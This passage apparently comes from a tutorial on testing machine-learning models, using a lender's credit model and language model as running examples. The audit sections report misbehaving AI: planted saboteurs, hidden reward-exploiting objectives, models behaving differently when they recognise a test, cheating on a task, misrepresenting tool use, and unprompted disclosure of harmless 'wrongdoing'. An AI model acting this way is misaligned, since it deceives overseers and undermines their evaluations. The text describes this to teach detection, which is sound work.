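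Leaving out the ordinary examples could make a model much worse at ordinary questions. When Luz de Araujo and Roth used only behavioural tests in the reading model's final round of training, its share of exactly correct answers on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Its combined score implies that it still passed about nine in ten of the behavioural tests.

For a rule like the lender's, the developer can do better than training on the 46 violations by using one of the methods Sharma and Wehrheim point to, which guarantee that a prediction can move in only one direction as a feature increases. No applicant, tested or not, would then get a higher predicted risk merely because the income column showed more. The guarantee would not correct the nurse's 12%, because that prediction can be wrong without breaking the rule. Where no such guarantee is available, the developer can train on some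 relations and keep others back for testing, as the lender did with 20,000 loans.

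## Searching for failures nobody thought to specify

A metamorphic relation can only catch a fault that somebody had in mind when they wrote it. The lender has a rule about income and another about missed payments, but none about people who return from abroad with short credit files, because nobody thought of them. Developers sometimes find such failures by luck, as when a researcher at OpenAI noticed the goblins. To find them more reliably, developers have to search without knowing what the failures will look like.

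Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that average scores on held-out data discourage this search, and arithmetic supports them. Suppose a fault affects 50 of the lender's 50,000 applicants a year. Removing it raises accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, while an afternoon's work on errors affecting ordinary applicants might raise it by 0.5 points. Testing on data from another place doesn't change this incentive if the developer still looks only at the average.

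Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue from examples and don't measure how developers respond to scores. They recommend designing tests for corner cases and ranking them by severity, as software engineers do. But developers can't design tests for corner cases they haven't thought of, so they also need ways to discover them.

### Stress tests on other places and times

A stress test runs a model on cases that differ from its training data in a known way. The lender's developer could proceed as follows:

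1. Collect loans with known outcomes from other periods, regions or sales channels, and keep each source separate.
2. Train ten copies of the model, changing only the random seed.
3. Run every copy on every source and record each copy's result as well as the average.
4. Compare the predictions with the outcomes, and the copies with each other.

The table gives invented results.

| Source | Loans | Share who defaulted | Lowest average prediction among the copies | Highest |
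|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loans | 20,000 | 8.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| A recession year | 5,000 | 13.0% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| A partner's website | 1,000 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 12.4% |

All ten copies underestimate the risk in the recession year by about four points, so choosing a different copy won't help. On the partner's loans, their predictions differ by more than six points, which suggests underspecification. Chance variation in who repaid cannot explain that difference, because every copy scored the same 1,000 borrowers. Chance could explain a gap of up to about two points between a prediction and the observed 9%, but the lowest and highest predictions are off by more than that.

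The medical studies show why the developer needs to test with both data from other sources and several copies of the model. DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray models did much worse at new hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease models all gave similar results on images from familiar cameras, but their results differed from one another on images from a new camera.

A good result can be misleading. If the model's shortcut also works on data from the new source, accuracy holds up, as it could for an X-ray model that relies on the patient's sex. The lender also knows outcomes only for people it accepted, and loans from the last 24 months don't have a final outcome yet. A developer who uses a stress test to pick the best copy of a model needs to check that copy on data from another source, because it may have scored best partly by luck.

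### Slice discovery

A slice is a subset of cases that share a property, and a model may do much worse on it than its average shows. In one of Mazhar and Galhotra's simulations, a feature that should no longer have mattered still changed predictions by 0.076 on average, but by 0.39 in a group that made up a tenth of the population. They knew in advance which groups to look at. Slice discovery is a way to find groups that nobody has named:

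1. Represent each case as a vector, which is a list of numbers. For a loan, these can be the columns of the application, rescaled so that large numbers such as income don't dominate. For an image or a text, developers can use the numbers that a neural network computes internally.
2. Group similar vectors with a clustering program.
3. Rank the groups by error.
4. Read the cases in the worst group and describe what they share.
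5. Turn the description into a rule, apply it to fresh cases, and see whether the error is still there.

For the lender, a suitable error for group $k$, with $n_k$ loans, is the gap between the average prediction and the share who defaulted:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in k} \big( f(x_i) - y_i \big)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if borrower $i$ defaulted and 0 otherwise. Suppose the developer searches half of the 20,000 held-out loans and finds a group of 160 with an average prediction of 14%, of whom only 5% defaulted. Most of the group are over 30 and have less than two years of credit history. In the other half, 150 loans fit that description. Their average prediction is 13%, and 11 of them (7.3%) defaulted. If 13% were right, 11 or fewer defaults would happen only about 2% of the time, so the model probably does overestimate the risk for these borrowers.

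The gap shrank from nine points to under six because a search tends to select groups that look bad partly by chance. Checking the gap on fresh cases is therefore important, especially when the program has compared many groups.

The search can't find very small groups. The held-out loans include only about eight borrowers like the nurse. If each had a 4% chance of default, none would default 72% of the time, and even if each had a 12% chance, none would default 36% of the time. The developer can learn about her only through a larger group she belongs to, such as older people with short credit files.

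The vectors also limit what the program can find. If they don't reflect moves between countries, people who moved will be spread across many groups. The description of a group can also be wrong, for example if the real link between the 160 borrowers is that one branch entered their data badly.

### Checks on what a model uses

A developer who suspects that a model ignores the evidence it should use can remove that evidence and check whether the model stays accurate. If a model still detects pneumonia with the lungs blacked out, it can get the answer from elsewhere in the image. The lender could give its language model a record of each credit decision, ask why the nurse was refused, then blank the record and ask again. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not come from the record.

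The typical error is to conclude too much about a model's original prediction from its behaviour on altered inputs. *LEX-EC* (2026), a study of personality classification by language models, draws on earlier experiments that removed parts of the input to make the point that this behaviour need not reveal how the model reached its original answer. An X-ray model might use the lungs when they are visible and fall back on the edges of the image when the lungs are blacked out. If accuracy collapses instead, the reason may be that the model was never trained on blacked-out images.

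A probe tests whether a model's internal numbers, called activations, contain information about an attribute such as nationality. The developer runs the model on data about people whose nationality they know, saves the activations, and trains a simple classifier to predict nationality from them. They then test the classifier on activations from other people's data.

A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the attribute. Suppose an X-ray model computes two numbers, $h_1$ for shadows in the lungs and $h_2$ for the brightness of the scanner, and its score for disease is

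$$s = 3h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2$$

If one hospital's scanner is brighter, a probe can identify the hospital from $h_2$, although changing $h_2$ never changes the score.

Mazhar and Galhotra show that a probe can detect an attribute that has no effect on a model's prediction and miss one that does. They took real chest X-rays and simulated the scanner styles of two hospitals. In one version, the hospital had no effect on the image, but the two shared a common cause. Switching the hospital therefore could not change the prediction, yet a probe still identified the hospital with an AUC of 0.724. In the other version, the hospital determined the scanner style. After the researchers applied a method that erases whatever a linear probe could detect about the hospital, switching hospitals still changed the predicted probability by about 1.5 percentage points.

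Their own framework, CAFÉ, tests for influence directly by recalculating dependent features, as with location and commuting distance. It therefore still works after a developer deletes a column. Suppose the lender deletes the column recording whether an applicant has lived abroad. If the nurse had never left, her credit file would be ten years long instead of eleven months, which would lower her predicted chance of default from 12% to 4%. Recalculating one dependent feature at a time shows which of them carries the influence.

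When Mazhar and Galhotra retrained a model without one feature's column, the feature kept 84% of its influence in one simulated dataset and 93% in another. Four standard checks that change only the feature itself detected no influence. In census data, CAFÉ estimated that sex kept 94% of its influence after its column was removed, largely because another column recorded "husband" or "wife". That figure depends on the order in which the researchers assumed the features affect one another, and nobody knows the true effect in real data.

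The effects of different routes can also cancel out. In one simulation, two routes changed the prediction by +0.53 and −0.50, so the total effect looked small although the model relied heavily on the feature. A later change to either route would have exposed that reliance. CAFÉ needs only the model's predictions, some data and a list of dependent features, and a full test of the simulated models took less than a second on a laptop. Applying it to text is still an open problem, because it is hard to say which words should change when an attribute changes.

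### Automated auditors

Conversations can't be tested by changing columns in a table, and they usually have no recorded outcome to check against. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which language models do most of the testing. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model turns it into a scenario, plays the user, and simulates any software that the tested model tries to operate. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message. A judge model then scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, so that people can read the most worrying transcripts.

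Anthropic tested 14 models with Petri, using 111 seeds. Some models, working for fictional organisations, tried to disclose wrongdoing they found in documents. They sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, a case that probably no one would have thought to write a test for in advance.

Petri is used to explore a model's behaviour, while its companion tool, Bloom, measures how common a known behaviour is (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). In Bloom, a model studies a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might provoke it, holds the conversations, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. To validate the tool, the researchers instructed models to adopt ten odd habits and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom's scores distinguished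 the two versions for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

The choice of auditor can change the result a great deal. One planted habit was to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. With GPT-5 as the auditor, average scores with and without the habit differed by about one point, compared with roughly six for the other auditors. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that results can also depend on the background information an auditor receives. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, part of the guide to Petri, therefore advises users to compare runs instead of relying on absolute scores.

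Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 seeds, rewrote unrealistic ones, and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, the rewriting and the filter led to a median drop of 47.3% in signs that Claude models recognised they were being tested. But the more realistic scenarios made some opportunities for misbehaviour so subtle that models missed them, and a developer could mistake this for good conduct.

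Petri's third version brought in Bloom and an add-on called Dish, and Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian Labs says Dish runs the tested model inside the software used with it in practice, with the same instructions and tools. The lender should test its language model inside its own application system, since the instructions there may produce behaviour that the model doesn't show when tested alone.

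A blind trial by Anthropic staff shows why people still need to read transcripts. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated audit produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results. The automated report and average scores exposed only one saboteur, but the researcher identified all five models correctly.

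The judge had detected the sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, but the averages did not show it, much as a held-out score does not show a rare fault. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The test was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### Whether automated grades match human ones

Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, and the next best reached 0.75. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably gave both models an advantage. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents act safely when they face a risk, the most common verdict of five judges matched the human label in 76.5% of 226 cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. When all five judges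 agreed, the rate rose to 97.7%, though unanimous cases are probably easier.

A high rate of agreement can mean very little if the behaviour is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the grader and a person agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined a program that detects whether an AI agent checks its own results. The human reviewer saw no checking in 75 of 81 cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time. The program being tested had a kappa of only 0.29.

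Human grades can also be wrong. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compared each of three judges with a person on ten transcripts. One judge agreed with the person on seven, and the researchers concluded that the person had misread the instructions. Ten transcripts are enough to expose a badly faulty judge but too few to measure an error rate precisely.

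Using several automated judges doesn't remove the mistakes they share. *Transect* (2026), which describes software for evaluating agents, warns that agreement between models doesn't establish that they are correct. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), human experts reconsidered two answers that automated judges had marked wrong and decided that both were right. These cases show that judges can be too strict in the same way, though two cases are too few to show how common this is.

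Judges can also make the same mistakes as the model they are grading. If the lender's model describes the nurse's years abroad as "an unstable period", a judge with the same association may rate the summary as accurate. A judge from another developer may help. People should also read some random transcripts, because reading only the high-scoring ones would miss the failures that the judge missed.

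### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its activations. Researchers often evaluate it with an auditing game, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and others try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had the objective of exploiting its reward signal, although its trainers had taught it to conceal this.

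People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built an automated investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of an open model and had the investigator examine each version 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many openings, which the tested model then continued outside the usual conversation format. Tools that used activations helped with some models but did less well overall. One of them, which breaks activations into patterns that people can label, raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, while other tools detected it in 14 or 15.

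No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points on the models hardest to audit. The investigator also made poor use of some tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue a text, it never did. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed, so a stronger investigator might get more from the same tools.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer method that translates activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The method was tested in a game where a single hidden motivation explained dozens of a model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Investigators without access to the training data found the motivation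 in 12% to 15% of attempts with this method, and in less than 3% with other tools.

The method also helped with a fault nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. But the descriptions can be false, and sometimes include details that are not in the text, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long transcript.

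Other recent methods look for behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary text. They then compare the two on new prompts. In simplified form, the score for a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x) = \lVert h_{\text{suspect}}(x) - h_{\text{reference}}(x) \rVert$$

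where $h$ stands for the activations. The public model never learned the hidden behaviour, so the difference is large for prompts that trigger it and for prompts with a similar meaning. An auditor can therefore notice a problem without guessing the exact trigger.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead train a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behaviour. The add-on detected all seven behaviours they planted. An earlier method missed some of them and reported false ones instead. The new add-on still reports false behaviours, but about half as often. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a little further training on a small, fixed set of examples can also bring out hidden behaviour. Researchers still need to compare this approach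 with other methods.

Most of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted through narrow fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

### Matching the method to the cause and the access

| Suspected cause | Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | Stress test, or removal of the evidence that should matter | Predictions, and cases with known outcomes from another source |
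| Underspecification | Stress test on several copies | The training data and the means to retrain |
| Too few similar cases in training | Slice discovery | Individual cases with outcomes, and activations or another source of vectors for images and text |
| A deleted feature that acts through others | CAFÉ | Predictions, data and a list of dependent features |
| An attribute encoded inside the model | Probe, followed by a test of influence | Activations and people whose attribute is known |
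| A habit spread by a reward or fine-tuning | Automated auditor | The ability to converse with the model |
| A behaviour with an unknown trigger | Interpretability | Activations or parameters, and for some methods the fine-tuning data |

All of these methods can miss a badly chosen target, because the recorded outcomes contain the same fault as the predictions. A search for slices will reveal the problem only if the developer ranks the groups by a more direct measure, such as money lost.

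The lender's choice of method may depend first on its access to the model, and only then on the cause of the failure. The lender owns its credit model, so it can retrain or inspect it as it likes. If it rents the language model from another company, it may only be able to send messages and read the replies. It can still run an automated audit inside its own software, but it would have to ask the provider for a probe or an interpretability audit.

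## Deciding how many tests are enough

A developer who has searched for failures, repaired them and found no more still has to decide when to stop testing. Suppose the lender's developer takes 3,000 new applications at random and has the language model summarise each one. A summary fails if it mentions a health condition that the applicant did not state, and all 3,000 pass. The developer can't claim that the model never makes this mistake, but can put an upper limit on how often it does.

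### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the share of all applications on which the model would fail. If the tests are independent random draws from those applications, the chance that all $n$ of them pass is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

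The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%, or 50 failures in the year's 50,000 applications. The true number may be zero, but a model that would fail on five applications a year would also pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time. Lowering the bound to five failures a year takes about 30,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one takes 150,000, which is three years' worth of applications.

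How many tests are enough depends on how many failures the lender would accept. Statistics can't provide that number, and anyone who writes a maximum error rate into law has to choose one too. Fifty invented illnesses a year might be tolerable if a loan officer compares every summary with the applicant's own messages, but not if nobody does.

If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, or 79 failures a year. After repairing the fault, the developer needs new applications for the next test, because it used the results from the old ones to change the model.

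### Tests that resemble one another

Developers often produce tests in bulk by filling in templates, such as "I missed your call because I was at [place]". If the model handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the next one too, so each extra version adds less evidence than a new, unrelated test would.

Suppose the 3,000 tests come from 100 templates with 30 versions each. The correlation $\rho$ within a template measures how much more alike its results are than results from different templates. At 0 the versions are as good as independent, and at 1 they all pass or fail together. With $m$ versions per template, the design effect is the factor by which this similarity inflates the variance of the measured failure rate:

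$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 29 \times 0.1 = 3.9$$

Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 3,000 tests to an effective sample of $3{,}000/3.9 \approx 769$. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.39%, or 195 failures a year instead of 50.

This bound is rough. If every test passes, the developer can't measure $\rho$, because there are no failures to show whether they come in clusters. They could estimate $\rho$ from an earlier version of the model that failed some tests, or try several values. At $\rho = 0.3$, the bound is 485.

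Writing more versions of the same templates barely helps. With 100 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size never exceeds 1,000, however many versions the developer adds. If the developer spread the same 3,000 tests over 1,000 templates, with three versions of each, they would be equivalent to 2,500 independent tests, and the bound would be 60 failures.

### Searching many slices

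A developer who looks for faults in many slices of the data will find some by chance. If the credit model is equally accurate everywhere and the developer checks 200 slices with a statistical test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, about ten slices will look faulty. Even with 20 independent slices, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). For 200 slices, the threshold for each is 0.025%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the slices overlap.

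The lender's search turned up borrowers over 30 with short credit files, who defaulted so rarely on fresh loans that luck alone would produce such a result only about 2% of the time. That was fairly convincing because the developer had tested only one description on the fresh loans. If the developer had tested five, the threshold would have been 1% and this group would not have met it, though the fault might still be real. Lowering the threshold prevents false alarms but misses more real faults, so it makes more sense before an expensive change to the model than when choosing which cases to read.

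Results with no failures need the same correction. Suppose the developer finds none of ten forbidden inferences in the 3,000 summaries and wants to be 95% confident that all ten bounds hold. Each bound may then be wrong only 0.5% of the time. Since $\ln 0.005 \approx -5.3$, each upper bound on the failure rate becomes $5.3/n$, which corresponds to 88 failures a year.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

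The rule of three is of little use to a company whose model answers millions of questions a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent at that scale.

 

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each test by measuring how close the model comes to failing. A question that produces a harmless answer today may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt, because a language model's answers vary. Their method has five steps:

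1. Collect a sample of queries from the same source as the queries the model will meet in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester can generate many answers and count. For one exact wording, the tester can calculate $p$ from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.
3. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities.
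4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, $Q(n) = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, for which the line is approximately straight.

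Suppose the lender measures the chance of an invented health condition for each of 1,000 applications. The table gives invented results.

| Riskiest application in | Chance that its summary invents a health condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 50,000 | About 1 in 100 | Forecast |

Summarising each of the 1,000 applications once would almost certainly have given a clean result, with no sign that the risk rises so steeply.

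The riskiest query isn't the only concern, because small risks add up. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 50,000 applications had an independent 1 in 50,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%, even though no single application would look dangerous.

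To check their forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely Claude models were to give harmful instructions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast this probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other forecasts must often have been off by a factor of a thousand or more. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, since they make a model look safer than it is. The researchers' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

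Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that repeatedly generated whole answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast based on only ten scores can change with the sample, and that the sample may miss the most extreme behaviour. They did not test deployments more than a thousand times larger than the sample, or ones in which people asked different kinds of questions. Attackers also adapt to a model, which a fixed set of queries can't reflect.

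### Tests of the method in 2026

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT and that were marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest message was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

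They trace such errors to the assumptions that the scores follow a straight line beyond the sample and that the sample includes the rare kinds of query that turn up in use. The nurse shows how the second assumption can fail. If people with her history are as rare among applicants as among past borrowers, about 40 in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a two-in-three chance of including nobody like her, while a year's 50,000 applications would include about 20 such people. If the model is especially prone to invent illnesses for people who mention hospitals and moving abroad, the ten highest scores in the sample may not reveal this.

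Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that a forecast from a small sample matches the highest scores in a much larger set. On the toxic messages, this cut the forecast's squared error to about a third and barely changed the model's other behaviour. But the training needs scores from a set as large as the deployment it imitates, and they tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

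Other work aims to reduce the computation these measurements need. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's risk more efficiently and uses the results in the same kind of forecast. Its test used 309 harmful questions in 25 paraphrases each, split at random into a sample and a simulated deployment. Nearly every question would therefore have had paraphrases in both, which makes the forecast easier than it would be for new questions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies, which could suit a lender that uses a rented model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* adds ways to study what rare failures have in common as well as how often they occur.

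### Forecasts from past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a more direct approach that OpenAI has tried. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last reply, and have the new model write one. An automated grader counts how many of the new replies show each unwanted behaviour, to forecast how often it will occur after release. The same grader then counts the behaviour in real conversations after release, so anyone with the data can check the forecast.

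In the main trial in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 behaviours, such as lying about the use of a tool. They registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the method and registered new ones in April, before looking at the outcomes. Across this and earlier releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5 in either direction. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 7.

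Many rates hardly change from one model to the next, so assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor worked about as well as the simulation, which was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better on average. Where rates had changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which cases those will be, and the comparison slightly favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong whenever rates change. The simulation was more clearly useful for predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among the larger changes, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

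The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real system. They calculate that if they had reproduced the system perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

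They also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and calculated how common a kind had to be for them to rule it out. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. To keep the total chance of a miss below 5%, they used the union bound and allowed 0.5% for each kind. For a behaviour to appear at least ten times with 99.5% probability, it must occur about 20 times on average, or in about 0.003% of replies. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4, which is evidence against any new kind more common than that, provided the audit is as sensitive as they assumed.

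OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so those need other methods. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million conversations without a failure, by the rule of three.

The lender can copy the basic idea by running a new language model on last year's messages from applicants. A company without past conversations could start from a public collection such as WildChat, but the results would be less accurate. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

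### Test cases unlike real use

Like a held-out score, every bound so far applies only to cases from the same source as the test cases. Suppose the developer drew the 3,000 applications from people who wrote in English, and 5,000 of the year's 50,000 applicants write in another language. If the model invents a health condition for 4% of those 5,000, there will be 200 failures, four times the upper bound calculated from the tests. Another 30,000 tests in English would tighten the bound without revealing any of these failures.

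Drawing tests at random from all recent applications avoids this mistake, but real use changes over time. For the typical behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made to the system's instructions rather than from changes in what people asked.

### Models that recognise a test

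A credit model gives the same output for the same application whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may detect a test and behave differently. If it does, more tests don't help, because they only measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests.

Conventional tests often contain obvious clues that they are tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of those simulated by replaying past conversations, so replaying removes most of the clues. These figures measure how well the model detects tests when asked, not how often it acts on that knowledge.

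Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in tests and in comparable real use. All six behaved worse in tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. A system can therefore look less safe than it is if the model misjudges the purpose of a test.

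Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and the added line may have revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence, which would fit Hsu and Arnesen's result.

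Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that this percentage does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. More generally, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

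The lender can measure the effect on its own system by running the same applications twice, once with the usual instructions and once with an added line saying that this is a test for made-up health conditions in the summaries. If the failure rate changes, the developer shouldn't apply the rule of three to any test whose inputs could reveal its purpose.

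## Handling outputs that cannot be checked, and monitoring after release

The lender will never find out whether its model was right about the nurse, however well it tests the model. If it wrongly approves someone, the default appears in its records within 24 months, but it has no record of whether a person it refused would have repaid. If it refuses 10,000 people a year, its records will look the same whether 8,000 of them would have repaid or all of them would have defaulted.

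### Outcomes that nobody observes

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. A lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. It can test a model on those loans as if they represented all applicants, but this introduces error. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could measure that error because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo approved normally. When a model was tested only on normal approvals, the estimate of its AUC for all applicants was typically off by about 0.12.

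A random sample like Monedo's is the most reliable remedy, but it costs money. If the lender approves 300 of its 10,000 refused applicants at random and 60 default at a cost of 5,000 each, it loses 300,000, minus the interest from the other 240. It also leaves those 60 people with debts they can't repay. After up to two years, the lender learns the default rate among refused applicants to within about 4.5 percentage points. The sample would probably include nobody like the nurse, since only about 20 such people apply each year.

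Another remedy is to find out whether refused applicants later repaid other lenders. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) does this by following the credit reports of both approved and refused applicants. The lender would have to pay for the reports and justify keeping data on people it turned away. It would also learn nothing about applicants who found no credit elsewhere. Applicants who defaulted on an expensive loan might also have repaid a cheaper one.

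Expert review is quicker. Loan officers could reread 300 refusals in 150 hours, at half an hour per refusal. They might notice that the nurse's file is short only because it leaves out her years abroad. But they can only give a second opinion, which nobody can check either.

The lender can also estimate the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues gave each refused applicant a random outcome, using an existing risk score as the chance of default, then tested the model on all applicants and averaged the results over many repetitions. This cut the typical error in the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. The method can work with imperfect scores, but if the existing score is wrong about people like the nurse, the estimate will contain the same error.

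Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, instead calculates how much the missing outcomes could matter. The lender has to state a limit, $\Gamma$, on how far the odds of default can differ between approved and refused people with the same recorded details. If a share $p$ of the approved people defaulted, the share among the refused people lies between

$$\frac{p}{p + \Gamma(1-p)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\Gamma p}{1 - p + \Gamma p}$$

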